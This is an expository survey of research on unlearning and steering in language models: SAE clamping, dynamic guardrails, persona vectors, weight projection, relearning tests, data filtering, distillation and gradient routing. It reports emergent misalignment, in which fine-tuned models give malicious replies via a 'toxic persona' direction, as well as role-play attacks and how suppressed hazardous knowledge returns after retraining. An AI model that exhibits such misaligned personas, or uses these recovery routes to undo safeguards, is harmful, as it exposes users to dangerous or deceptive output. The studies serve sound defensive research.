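Let *h* = (2, 1) and *d* = (0.6, 0.8). Then *h* · *d* = 2, and subtracting 2*d* from *h* gives *h*′ = (0.8, −0.6), which has no component along *d*. The edit also reduces the strength of a second feature with the direction (1, 0) from 2 to 0.8, because that direction overlaps with *d*, and only features at right angles to *d* are unaffected.

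Clamping sets the component to a chosen value *m*:

h′ = h + (m − h · d)d

Projection is the case *m* = 0. With a positive *m*, the same formula made Gemma-2 reply in German in the stitching experiments. A negative *m* pushes the stream in the opposite direction. Researchers also use subtraction, h′ = h − αd, which subtracts the same amount at every token and so can remove too little or too much of the feature.

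With an SAE, the developer clamps a feature's strength z to a chosen value m by adding (m − z)d to the stream h, where d is the feature's direction. The encoder computes z with its own weights, so z usually differs from h · d, and setting z to zero may leave a component of h along d.

To make the change permanent, one can project the weights instead. If a block's output matrix is *W*, the edited matrix is

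W′ = W − d(dᵀW)

For any input *x*, W′x equals Wx minus its component along *d*, so the block can no longer write in that direction. Editing every matrix that writes to the stream, including the one that supplies the token vectors, has the same effect as projecting out *d* after every write, ignoring constant terms and rescaling. The blocks still compute everything they computed before and lose only this one output direction.

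### When later layers write the feature again

An intervention at a single depth can come too late to stop one layer from using a feature and too early to stop another. Suppose layer 10 adds 3 units along *d*, layer 12 uses them, and layer 15 adds 2 more units computed from other information. Projecting out *d* after layer 11 removes the first 3 units before layer 12 can use them, but layer 20 still receives the 2 units from layer 15. Projecting out *d* after layer 19 removes all 5 units before layer 20, but layer 12 has already used the first 3 and may have passed the result on along another direction.

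There is little direct evidence on how often this happens. The closest comes from *The Assistant Axis* (2026), in which Lu, Gallagher and colleagues limited activations along one direction in the residual stream. They found that they had to do this at several layers at once to get useful effects. The best settings covered 8 of the 64 layers in Qwen 3 32B and 16 of the 80 in Llama 3.3 70B, late in both models. They computed a separate direction for each layer, which also allows for the drift that crosscoders revealed.

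How well steering works depends on the kind of activation as well as the depth. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) examines sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users or flatter them at the expense of the truth. Probes on MLP activations detected sycophancy accurately, but steering with the directions they found often failed to change behaviour, so a direction that reveals a property may have little influence on it. Steering in the attention heads worked better.

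### Clamping biology features

In *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) ran an early test of removing knowledge. They tested two small instruction-tuned models from Google, Gemma 2B and Gemma 2 2B, on the 1,273 multiple-choice biology questions in the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), which stand in for hazardous knowledge. To exclude lucky guesses, they kept only questions that a model answered correctly in all 24 orders of the four options, which left 172 for Gemma 2B.

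One SAE feature in the middle of Gemma 2B responded to text about natural selection, mutation and adaptation. Farrell and colleagues clamped it to different values while the model answered a question about antibiotic resistance in bats. With the feature clamped to zero, the model still gave the correct option a probability above 0.99. The answer began to shift at values between −10 and −15, and at about −20 the model gave a wrong option a probability above 0.99. Performance on unrelated exam questions did not fall until the clamp went below −30.

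The failure at zero fits the earlier picture of overlapping contributions, in which a large push overrides the knowledge instead of deleting it. The model's confidence in the wrong option also suggests overriding, since a model that had lost the fact should be unsure.

To cover more of the subject, Farrell and colleagues discarded features that were often active on Wikipedia text, ranked the rest by how often they were active on papers related to bioweapons, and clamped the top 10, 20 or 50. In Gemma 2 2B, this lowered WMDP scores about as much as Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), a fine-tuning method that distorts a model's activations on hazardous text and keeps them steady on ordinary text. Clamping lowered scores on unrelated exam questions more than RMU did, but appeared to raise the prediction error on web text less. The researchers concluded that either SAEs or the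 intervention method would have to improve greatly.

They also tested whether the feature directions themselves mattered. When a chosen biology feature became active, they injected a random feature's direction instead of its own. This made unlearning much weaker in Gemma 2 2B, but worked just as well as the original directions in Gemma 2B. In Gemma 2B, the SAE may therefore have served mainly to detect biology, and any large change to the activations would have disrupted the answer.

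### Acting only on relevant inputs

A biology feature can become active on a single word in an essay about something else, and a fixed clamp will disturb the model there too. Muhamed, Bonato and colleagues (2025), in *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning*, avoid this by looking at the whole input first. Their method, Dynamic SAE Guardrails (DSG), has three steps:

1. Choose features whose squared activations are high on the forget set relative to the retain set.
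2. For each input, calculate ρ, the share of tokens on which at least one chosen feature is active.
3. If ρ exceeds a threshold, clamp all the chosen features to a large negative value on every token. Otherwise leave the model alone.

The threshold is usually the 95th percentile of ρ on the retain set, so the method accepts false alarms on about 5% of that text. Muhamed and colleagues tested Gemma 2 2B on the 522 WMDP biology questions that it always answered correctly. For each method, they report the setting that forgot the most while keeping at least 99% of the original accuracy on a selection of MMLU questions:

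| Method | WMDP biology | MMLU selection |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 100% | 100% |
| Fixed clamping, as in Farrell and colleagues | 59.2% | 99.0% |
| RMU | 50.0% | 99.5% |
| DSG | 29.6% | 99.3% |

Guessing would give 25%, so DSG left little hazardous knowledge that this test could detect. Part of the gain came from choosing features better, which lowered WMDP accuracy by 8% on average at the same clamp strength. The rest came from the threshold. With fixed clamping, strong settings removed the hazardous answers but also reduced MMLU accuracy.

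The MMLU questions in both studies of biology came from American history, geography, computer science and human ageing. They are an easy test because these subjects are not closely related to virology. MUSE, a second benchmark in the DSG study, is more demanding. One of its tasks is to forget some BBC news articles and keep others, and another is to forget the Harry Potter novels and keep a fan encyclopedia about them. On the news task, DSG cut the knowledge score from 29.5 to 0.4 for the articles to be forgotten, and only from 26.8 to 25.7 for those to be kept. For the novels, it cut the score from 33.9 to 1.8 without reducing knowledge of the encyclopedia.

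These results are surprisingly good for such similar material. However, as with the profiles in the image experiments, the models had learned both collections during recent fine-tuning, which may make the collections easier to separate. In both tasks, DSG also cut word-for-word reproduction by only about 44% and missed the benchmark's target range for privacy leakage.

*Test-Time Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder* (Li, Duan and colleagues, 2026) introduces ARIA, a successor that blocks replies instead of editing features. A linear classifier trained on SAE features recognises when the model is entering a forbidden subject, and ARIA then replaces the reply with "I don't know." The classifier uses how often each feature is active in the reply, its highest value, and its highest value in the first 64 tokens. Li, Duan and colleagues describe unlearning as a form of access control. On WMDP's cybersecurity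 questions, ARIA lowered accuracy significantly and kept MMLU within 1% of the original in models with 1 to 1.5 billion weights.

In this design, if the replacement reply reveals nothing, average leakage is at most the detector's miss rate times the worst possible leak. Average damage to other subjects is at most its false-alarm rate times the worst possible damage. Closely related subjects remain a problem, but now one of classification, because the detector must distinguish a dangerous question about viruses from a harmless one. The bounds are averages over a given set of inputs, so they do not cover a user who searches for inputs the detector misses.

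### Writing the removal into the weights

In *The Knowledge Microscope*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025) rule out steering for private data because the developer would have to repeat it every time the model runs, and someone who asks a company to erase their phone number may not be satisfied if the model still contains it. Their method, FeatureErase, finds the SAE features that respond to a private fact, traces each one back through the SAE to the hidden MLP units that contribute most to it, and sets the corresponding weights in the MLP's second weight matrix to zero.

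They fine-tuned two Gemma 2 models on 1,500 invented facts, such as social security numbers, each with six phrasings. The table compares FeatureErase with deleting the neurons that a localization method selected:

| Measure | 2B, features | 2B, neurons | 9B, features | 9B, neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fails to answer the private question | 81% | 62% | 70% | 58% |
| Fails when the question is rephrased | 77% | 25% | 67% | 20% |
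| Still answers unrelated questions | 60% | 19% | 65% | 20% |

Targeting features worked better than deleting neurons, especially on rephrased questions, and changed perplexity only about a third as much. But the 9B model still answered the private question 30% of the time, and both models failed on at least a third of unrelated questions. Neuron deletion is also a weak baseline, as the LACUNA results for other methods suggest.

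The difference from DSG probably comes more from when each method acts than from the quality of the features. DSG leaves most inputs untouched, whereas deleted weights are missing for every input, including those where the model used the same weights for something else. The mapping from features back to weights is also crude. The researchers call it suboptimal, and it works only with SAEs trained on MLP layers.

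In the same study, zeroing a single feature in the residual stream activations lowered the probability of a correct factual completion by about 60%, which seems to contradict the result for the bat question. The results may differ because the completion task required the models to produce the missing word of a short statement, whereas a WMDP question lists the correct answer among its options.

### Persona vectors

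Steering aims at how a model responds instead of what it knows. Runjin Chen and others introduced persona vectors in 2025 as directions for character traits such as sycophancy or a tendency to hallucinate, meaning to make things up. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, describe the recipe. Researchers instruct a model to show the trait in one set of replies and to avoid it in another. At each layer, they average the residual stream over the tokens of each reply and subtract one group's mean from the other's:

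v = mean(h, replies with the trait) − mean(h, replies without it)

Subtracting a multiple of *v* while the model generates text should weaken the trait, and adding it should strengthen it. Researchers can also add *v* during fine-tuning, a method called preventative steering. If the training data encourage sycophancy, the added vector already supplies it, so the weights need to change less to produce it. The developer removes the vector before using the model.

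Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, tested both uses on two Qwen2.5 models and Llama 3.1 8B. The original models showed sycophancy and hallucination only 4% to 34% of the time, and subtracting the vector brought both traits below 6%. Coherence stayed at or above 89%, except when suppressing hallucination in Llama, which lowered it to 40%. Fine-tuning on bad examples raised the rates of both traits to between 89% and 100%, and preventative steering only partly reduced this rise. At the highest steering strength, sycophancy was still 28% in Llama and 60% and 76% in the two Qwen models, and hallucination was at least 70% in all three.

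Increasing the strength did little harm on the usual measures. Coherence held up and MMLU scores varied by at most 2.1 percentage points, but other behaviour changed. With the hallucination vector, the share of harmful requests that succeeded on one benchmark fell from 61% to 22% in Llama and from 91% to 6% in the larger Qwen model, a far larger change than in hallucination itself. The sycophancy vector had smaller and less consistent effects. In the larger Qwen model, it raised compliance with unsafe prompts on another benchmark from 42% to 59%.

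Most of these side effects were improvements, and each result comes from a single run. Fine-tuning on the hallucination data also seems to have weakened refusals by itself, so the vector may mainly have counteracted that effect. Still, a trait direction can evidently overlap with refusal in ways that MMLU does not detect.

Zeng and colleagues extended the method to 53 traits in two open models. In Qwen3-8B, 24 traits were already strong without steering, 28 weak traits became stronger with it, and one resisted it. Steering had the largest effect on traits the models do not normally show, such as exaggeration, hallucination and sycophancy. In gpt-oss-20b, the other model, the method failed for "evil" because the model refused to write evil examples. A vector from a fine-tuned copy still produced the trait in the unmodified model. Safety training had made the behaviour hard to elicit but had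 not removed the direction that produces it.

### A persona behind broad misbehaviour

An experimenter has to choose a persona vector's trait in advance. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) instead started from an observed change in behaviour and looked for the features behind it. Earlier research had shown that fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o on insecure code also makes it give malicious replies to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. Wang and colleagues produced the same effect by fine-tuning on bad advice about health, law or car maintenance.

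Researchers trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) with 2.1 million features on the middle layer of GPT-4o and recorded each feature's average activation on 44 test questions before and after harmful fine-tuning. They then steered the model with each of the 1,000 features whose activation had increased most. Ten of these had the strongest control over misbehaviour. The most powerful activated on speech by morally dubious characters and on prompts that ask a model to play such a character, so they called it the "toxic persona" feature.

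Adding this direction to the original GPT-4o made it give malicious answers, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models suppressed them. The researchers limited the steering strength so that at most 10% of replies became incoherent, which would still be a high rate for a commercial product. Strengthening the feature led to more illegal recommendations but not to more factual errors, so it does not account for all the harmful behaviour. Strengthening a feature for sarcasm did produce more factual errors. SAE features also vary with the random seed, so an SAE trained with a different seed might divide up these personas differently.

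Later studies make it less likely that this was peculiar to one model. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found related features in four open models. Steering single features made well-behaved models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and returned misaligned models to nearly their original rates of such answers. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports extracting the relevant directions before any harmful fine-tuning. The narrow training seems mostly to strengthen a character the model had already learned from its pretraining text.

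This would explain why the damage is so easy to reverse. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a model misaligned by insecure code on just 120 examples of secure code, and its misalignment score fell to 0.1%. Fine-tuning on the same amount of good health advice instead also weakened the broad persona, reducing the score to 0.5%, but that model remained more likely to write insecure code.

### Limiting drift from the Assistant

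Lu and colleagues looked for a single direction that covers many bad behaviours. They had three models play 275 roles, from editor to ghost, and defined the "Assistant Axis" as the average activation of the default assistant minus the average over the roles. Models tended to move away from the assistant end in emotional conversations or when users pressed them about their own nature, and harmful replies were more common further from that end.

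The remedy, activation capping, is a clamp that acts in one direction only:

h′ = h − v · min(h · v − τ, 0)

where *v* is the axis, scaled to length 1. If the component along *v* is above τ, the minimum is zero and nothing changes. If it is below, the formula raises it to τ. This reduced harmful replies to role-playing attacks by nearly 60% without lowering scores on four tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. As with DSG, the condition probably helps to protect other abilities. It is less selective than it sounds, however, because the best τ was close to the average for ordinary assistant replies, so the cap presumably also acts on many normal ones. The right value also varies between languages. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) found that thresholds set in English do not carry over to other languages.

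### Why behaviour may be easier to change

A single direction can change a model's persona in every conversation because a persona is a selection among behaviours the model can already produce. The edit succeeds if the model behaves differently, even if it could still play the villain. A body of knowledge consists of many separate facts, which no single selection controls. The feature for natural selection affected the model's answer to the question about bats, but Farrell and colleagues needed many features to cover more of the subject. A user could still retrieve any fact those features missed by asking about it.

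Some evidence from steering fits this explanation. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) reports that steering raised hallucination scores by over 60 points more than prompting did, but did 40 to 60 points worse than prompting for particular identities such as Marie Curie. Playing Curie convincingly requires specific knowledge, which one direction can hardly supply. However, most such experiments strengthen a trait, and bringing out a behaviour may be easier than reliably suppressing it.

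The comparison is also somewhat unfair because researchers hold behavioural edits to a lower standard. They count a 60% reduction in harmful replies as a success, but would count knowledge removal as a failure if the model still gave 40% of its original answers about pathogens. Steering would look much weaker if it had to stop every prompt from bringing the behaviour back. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) describes these vectors as a summary of what the model represents, not a full account of the mechanism, so the model may still be able to produce the same behaviour in other ways.

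### Suppression when the weights stay in place

The main objection to all the runtime methods is that they delete nothing. Farrell and colleagues acknowledge that the original knowledge is still in the weights. Anyone with the weights can recover the original model by running it without the clamp. Projecting the weights is harder to undo, but the blocks that compute the forbidden answer remain and may express it along other directions.

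The usual reply is that many users never have the weights. If the developer runs the model and people reach it only through an interface, they see only its output and cannot read the activations or switch off a clamp. Farrell and colleagues suggest their method for this case, and Muhamed and colleagues designed DSG's defences for it. Suppression even has advantages here, because it can leave the model unchanged on most requests, and the developer could switch it off for vetted biologists or adjust it when an error is found.

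This reply is convincing for a hosted model if the detector and the clamp are reliable, but a low average score on a fixed set of questions does not establish that they are. Muhamed and colleagues themselves warn that DSG does not guarantee complete removal. The reply fails for models whose weights are public or stolen, and it does not satisfy a legal duty to erase someone's data. It is also weaker if the developer lets customers fine-tune the model, since training can change the activations a detector depends on.

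## Whether removed knowledge returns after further training

Clamping a feature doesn't change the weights, so the knowledge stays in them. Pruning, weight editing and fine-tuning do change the weights and could in principle delete the knowledge, but a model's answers don't show whether it is gone. A model that gives the wrong year for an event may have lost the date, or may still store it and have learned not to produce it.

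Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, make this difference precise with an example. The World Health Organization dates from 1948. Suppose it had begun in 1949 instead, and a model had learned that year from its training text. An unlearning method that truly removes the date should leave the same weights in both cases, apart from the randomness of training. In symbols, removal requires

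I(U(θ), Y) = 0

where *Y* is the correct answer, θ is the trained weights, U(θ) is the weights after unlearning, and *I* is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. A wrong answer does not establish this. If a model could choose only between 1948 and 1949 and reliably picked the wrong one, it would score zero and still reveal the right year.

Examining a model's internals can also be misleading. Deeb and Roger note that linear probes find little hazardous knowledge in models treated with RMU, the method that distorts activations on hazardous text, yet carefully designed prompts have extracted such knowledge from them.

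### Retraining on some facts and testing others

Further training is a stronger test because it can undo suppression. But training on the removed facts might teach them again. Deeb and Roger therefore split the removed facts into two groups, retrain the model on one group and test it only on the other. The facts must be independent, so that learning the first group doesn't help with the second. The dates of unrelated events are fairly independent. Because the unlearning method treated both groups alike, training that undoes the suppression of one should also undo it for the other. If the model can then recall the dates in the second group, they were probably still in its weights after unlearning.

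Deeb and Roger tested three methods, mainly on Llama 3 8B: RMU, training on incorrect answers, and gradient difference, which trains a model to do worse on the forget set and well on the retain set. They measured

recovery rate = (accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining) / (accuracy of the original model after retraining)

on the facts left out of the retraining. For knowledge from pretraining, the rate was at least 88% for every method, in settings that cost at most 5% of the accuracy on retained material. This slightly overstates the recovery, because guessing already gives 25%. If the original model scored 75%, for example, a rate of 88% would mean a score of 66%, which is 82% of the original's lead over guessing. Even so, most of the knowledge was hidden rather than gone.

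Deeb and Roger also applied RMU so strongly that accuracy on retained material fell to 25%, and retraining still restored high accuracy on the dates. The need to protect other abilities therefore does not explain the failure.

The results differed for facts learned in recent fine-tuning. For invented birthdays, the recovery rate was high for RMU but below 35% for the other two methods. A model that had never seen the birthdays reached 31.2% after the same retraining, so this test detected little remaining knowledge after those two methods. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes relatively superficial changes, which are easy to reverse. They tried only one such dataset, but the result is a reason for caution about benchmarks that use invented people, including LACUNA, whose leakage test had a similar design.

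They also checked that the test can detect knowledge that is certainly present. They taught a model birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then trained only the second half to forget some of them. Accuracy fell to 35% on the birthdays to be forgotten and was 82% on the others. Retraining quickly brought accuracy on the forgotten birthdays back to 83%, so one part of a network can evidently suppress what another part still stores. If retraining recovers nothing, the result is less conclusive, because the model could suppress each fact in a separate place, and lifting the suppression from some facts would then leave the rest suppressed.

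### Results since 2024

Later tests have mostly had similar results. Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, applied six unlearning methods to Yi-6B, an open model with 6 billion weights. For two of the methods, accuracy on the forget set was about 77% after one round of unlearning and brief retraining, compared with 78.9% originally. Repeated rounds sometimes ruined the model's performance on everything. Retraining could restore it even then, but special prompts and worked examples recovered nothing. A model may therefore still have knowledge that prompts fail to extract.

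In other runs the collapse was permanent. Xu and colleagues found only one case that seemed to combine lasting loss of the target with little damage elsewhere.

Most of this retraining used the forget set itself, so some of the gain could be new learning. Retraining on unrelated text also raised performance, though more slowly, and that text is unlikely to have taught the removed material. But the forget sets included scientific abstracts and code, and a damaged model that regains its general ability with such text will do better on them whether or not it has recovered their specific content. Deeb and Roger's tests on separate facts are better evidence that specific knowledge returns.

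*De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) introduces a method that slows relearning in Llama 2. Several standard methods let facts about invented authors return rapidly. A model treated with the new method resisted relearning better, but not as well as one retrained without the data.

Knowledge may also come back when nobody is trying to recover it. *CATA* (2026) describes models that received a series of requests to forget particular classes. Accuracy on each class dropped after its removal, then partly recovered as the models processed later requests. This was a classification task, so it is uncertain how often the same happens to facts in language models. In their survey *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) conclude that the choice of recovery test affects the reported results and that current evidence doesn't establish that removal survives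 later updates.

### A control that never saw the material

A model that never saw the material is a fair control only if it is otherwise the same as the unlearned model and receives the same further training. Suppose the unlearned model's score rises from 25% to 60% and the control's rises from 25% to 50%. Only the 10-point difference then suggests that the unlearned model kept some of the removed knowledge.

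Scores can rise even when the new training contains no correct information. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) took models whose training data had excluded text on biological threats and trained them on deliberately false documents about the subject. The models' scores on questions about it often rose. The researchers suspect that text about biology made the models better at exploiting clues in the questions. Answer length is one such clue, since always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the full set of biology questions. Without a control, an experimenter could easily mistake this gain for returning knowledge.

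Few studies include a control model retrained without the unwanted data, because retraining is expensive. Qiu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models*, consider it generally infeasible for large language models. Researchers who want the comparison usually have to work with small models or invented facts.

### What filtered models withstood

*Deep Ignorance* provides the comparison at a larger scale. O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. They trained some on unfiltered data and others on data from which they had removed documents related to biological threats. The strictest filter removed 8% to 9% of the documents. They found no loss of unrelated abilities in the filtered models.

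They then trained the models further on biothreat-related text. The filtered models substantially resisted this training for up to 10,000 steps, or about 300 million tokens. Safeguards added after pretraining had typically failed within a few hundred steps, so the improvement was more than tenfold.

Further training on unrelated text is a milder test and even more informative about hidden knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues compared the filtered models with models trained on unfiltered data and then given circuit breaking, a form of fine-tuning that redirects a model's activations on harmful text. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly made circuit breaking ineffective but did not raise the filtered models' scores. Since the new text was not about biology, the knowledge that the circuit-broken models recovered must already have been in their weights.

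What filtering achieved has limits. The 300 million tokens equal only about 0.05% of the original training, which O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge is not a large amount in absolute terms. Better recovery methods might also exist. The filtered models lacked the facts, but they could still answer biology questions when given a passage containing the answer.

Filtering also seems less suited to removing behaviour than to removing knowledge. In other studies, models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to prompt into harmful replies than models trained with it. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise scientific facts come from a small set of documents, while a tendency such as toxicity requires no precise knowledge and can emerge from many sources.

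### Starting again with fresh weights

Filtering has to happen before training. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* examines whether a developer can get a similar result afterwards. Its first experiment helps show where the leftover knowledge is. The researchers trained one small model on English and Korean and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's outputs until the two behaved almost identically. Judged by its outputs alone, the bilingual model had lost its Korean. Yet with further training on Korean, it regained the language much faster than the English-only model learned it.

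A third model started from random weights and learned to copy the same outputs. It learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model. The two copies had the same teacher and behaved almost identically, so the difference came from their starting weights. The weights inherited from the bilingual model held a residue that did not show in the outputs. The result was similar for models that could do arithmetic, where the abilities to remove were multiplication and division.

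In practice a developer has no English-only model to copy. The researchers therefore used an ordinary unlearned model as the teacher and trained a fresh network on its outputs, a process called distillation. The new network kept most of the wanted abilities and relearned the unwanted ones much more slowly than its teacher. In some cases it was nearly as slow as a model trained on filtered data. Poor teachers gave weaker results. In arithmetic, for example, RMU left a teacher with only 62% accuracy on addition and subtraction, compared with 80% for the best method, and its student was also less robust.

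Training a fresh network is expensive, so the researchers also tried resetting the weights only partly. Their method, UNDO, starts the student from

θ′ = (1 − α)θ + αβN

where θ is the unlearned model's weights, *N* is random noise, β sets the size of the noise and α sets how much of the old weights to discard. The student then learns to copy the unlearned model. A larger α makes the removal last longer but requires more training to repair the damage. At its strongest setting, UNDO was as robust as retraining on perfectly filtered data and used 60% to 80% of the compute. It also required labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data. This is a real saving over retraining, but still far more expensive than ordinary unlearning.

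The gains were less clear in a more realistic test with Gemma 2 2B and WMDP's questions about hazardous subjects. UNDO slowed relearning but lowered MMLU scores by 4.88% on average, and other methods offered a similar trade-off. The researchers think the cause was too little repair training, which used only 0.015% as much text as the original pretraining.

Shrinking the weights without adding noise also worked, so the main requirement seems to be general damage to the network. But UNDO changes every weight, so its success doesn't show whether the residue is concentrated in a few layers or spread throughout the model. Researchers could find out by resetting one group of layers at a time and repeating the relearning test. One plausible explanation for the residue is that fine-tuning rarely moves a network far from its starting weights, as the experiments on copied layers showed. Ordinary unlearning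 may therefore leave most of the relevant computation in place and change only whether the model uses it.

### Working out a fact from what remains

A model can also recover a fact without any further training, by inferring it from other facts. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the Harry Potter novels, in which a model might no longer state that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings but still retain the fact that Arthur and Molly Weasley are the parents of both. Deeb and Roger deliberately excluded such connections between the facts they retrained on and those they tested, so their test doesn't measure this kind of recovery.

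Wang and colleagues search for chains of facts that support a target and then choose which links to remove. A chain fails if any one of its facts is missing, so removing one fact from each is enough. Suppose a model's confidence is 0.9 that Arthur is Ron's father, 0.6 that he is Ginny's father, 0.8 that Molly is Ron's mother and 0.7 that she is Ginny's mother. Each parent provides one chain. Removing both facts about Ginny breaks the two chains, and the confidence scores of the removed facts add up to 1.3, compared with 3.0 for all four facts. The researchers look for the set with the lowest total, known as a minimum cut, to try to preserve the facts with the highest confidence scores.

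They tested 100 target facts in each of two recent models, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma4-31B. The table shows the results for a method that makes the original answers less likely while training on a retain set. The first score for each model measures how far unlearning weakened the supporting chains, from 0 for no change to 1 for all chains broken. The second is the share of nearby facts on which the model's answer stayed the same:

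| Facts to unlearn | Chains weakened, Qwen | Nearby facts unchanged, Qwen | Chains weakened, Gemma | Nearby facts unchanged, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targets only | 0.555 | 94.8% | 0.387 | 92.6% |
| Targets and all supporting facts | 0.947 | 61.3% | 0.999 | 19.6% |
| Targets and the minimum cut | 0.883 | 89.1% | 0.583 | 84.4% |

Removing every supporting fact did serious damage, especially in Gemma. It reduced scores on nearby facts and a general reasoning test to zero with two of the five unlearning methods. The minimum cut avoided most of this damage but left many of Gemma's chains usable. The approach also became less effective with more targets. In Qwen, the average score across the five methods fell from 0.99 for 50 facts to 0.73 for 200, perhaps partly because the search missed more of the chains.

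These scores reflect the model's confidence in the supporting facts. Wang and colleagues did not retrain the models afterwards, so the facts in the cut might only be hidden and could return with further training.

It is debatable whether recovery by inference counts as a failure of unlearning. A model that had never read that Ron and Ginny are siblings, but had read about their parents, could make the same inference. Recovery by inference is therefore consistent with erasing the influence of particular documents, but not with keeping the fact from users. To keep the fact from users, the developer has to give up some harmless knowledge as well.

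### Hidden knowledge and general ability

When pruning or editing lowers a model's accuracy on a subject, the changed part may have stored the knowledge or only helped to express it. Experiments that only switch parts off cannot distinguish these cases, but the relearning test helps to do so. If the model regains the knowledge much faster than a control model that was never exposed to the subject learns it, the changed part did not hold all of it. The same comparison applies to models trained with removable modules.

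The filtered and distilled models show that a network can lack a body of knowledge and still do nearly everything else. This doesn't show that an ordinary model stores that knowledge in a separate place, because neither method had to find it. Filtering kept the model from learning it, and distillation rebuilt the network without it.

Removed knowledge can also return quickly because of a model's general ability. A model that has learned cell biology has less to learn about a particular virus than one that hasn't, even if neither was trained on text about the virus. The control therefore needs the same background knowledge as the unlearned model. This is hard to arrange because a broad filter also removes related material. O'Brien and colleagues chose to filter too much rather than too little, so their models may have learned slowly partly because they lacked background knowledge.

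In the ten-unit layer, task A returns quickly after the cautious removal because the shared units remain. But a network trained only on task B would also have those units, and could learn task A just as quickly. In that case, the fast return would result from keeping task B rather than from a failed removal, and no edit could prevent it without damaging task B.

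## Training models with removable modules

If developers know before training what knowledge they may later need to remove, they can choose which weights will learn it instead of searching for those weights afterwards. *LACUNA* used this approach to put invented personal details in known weights. Other researchers apply it to whole subjects, such as biology, so that deleting the chosen weights after training removes the model's knowledge of the subject.

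### A mask on the backward pass

Training handles each example in two passes. The forward pass computes the output and its error. The backward pass then uses the error to compute each weight's gradient, which is how much a small change in that weight would change the error. Training then adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error.

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, leave the forward pass alone and mask part of the backward pass. If *a* is a layer's activations and *m* is the mask, the layer passes on

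m · a + (1 − m) · stop(a)

where stop(a) has the same value as *a*, but training treats it as a constant. The sum always equals *a*, so the mask doesn't affect the output. It only multiplies the gradient by *m*. A value of 1 leaves learning through a unit unchanged, and 0 blocks it. By choosing a different mask for each kind of data, the developer controls which weights learn from which data.

Cloud and colleagues first tried this on a small network that compresses images of handwritten digits into 32 numbers and redraws them. They routed the digits 0 to 4 to the first 16 numbers and 5 to 9 to the other 16, with a penalty that kept the numbers small. A separate decoder given only the second half could redraw 5 to 9, but produced almost the same image for every digit from 0 to 4. A network trained on only one group can redraw the other with little error, so the two groups must share many features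 and would not separate like this without routing.

### Expand, route, ablate

For language models, Cloud and colleagues turned routing into a removal procedure with three steps:

1. *Expand.* Add neurons with random weights to some of the layers.
2. *Route.* Train the model from scratch. On chosen tokens in the text to be forgotten, slow, stop or even reverse learning in the original neurons of those layers, so that the new neurons do most of the learning.
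3. *Ablate.* Delete the new neurons, then fine-tune very briefly on the retained text to repair the damage.

They tested routing on a model with 28 million weights, using a collection of children's stories. The forget set was the stories that contained a word such as "forest" or "tree", which made up a fifth of the collection. When all of these stories were labeled, a model trained on filtered data resisted retraining best. The routed model did about as well as RMU once they corrected for its weaker general performance. When some labels were missing, routing beat filtering. But routing also made the model worse at the retained stories, and the damage grew with the amount of text routed.

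In a larger test, on a model with 0.7 billion weights, they routed only 20 tokens, such as "virus", "DNA" and "vaccine", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting those neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on text about hazardous biology and by 1.94 on general web text, so the module was not separate at that point. Fine-tuning on general text for 32 steps repaired most of the general damage. After they then briefly retrained the model on two hazardous documents, its loss was still 0.18 above the original level on hazardous text and 0.03 above it on general text. The increase on hazardous text was 0.17 when they excluded the 20 routed tokens, so the model had lost more than its ability to predict those words. However, retraining on two documents is a very mild test of whether the model can relearn the material.

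### Absorption

The main reason to prefer routing to filtering is that routing can work even when some of the unwanted data are unlabelled. If the labels were complete, developers could simply leave the unwanted data out. Cloud and colleagues found that routing a few labelled examples also localized related material that they had not routed. In one model, they routed only the token "California" to one dimension of the residual stream. The tokens most closely aligned with that dimension then also included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento".

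They call this effect absorption. Their explanation is that labelled data build features in the chosen region that also help the model predict similar unlabelled data. This reduces the error on the unlabelled data, so the other weights have less to learn.

A network with two weights shows how this could work. Suppose its output on every unwanted example is w₁ + w₂, the correct output is 1, and both weights start at 0. Labelled examples may change only w₂. If the labelled examples come first, w₂ rises to 1. Unlabelled examples then produce no error, so w₁ stays at 0, and deleting w₂ removes the ability completely. If labelled and unlabelled examples alternate from the start, w₂ learns from both kinds and w₁ learns only from the unlabelled ones, so they end at 2/3 and 1/3. Deleting w₂ then leaves a third of the ability. If the labelled examples were filtered out instead, the network would still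 train on the unlabelled ones and learn the ability in full.

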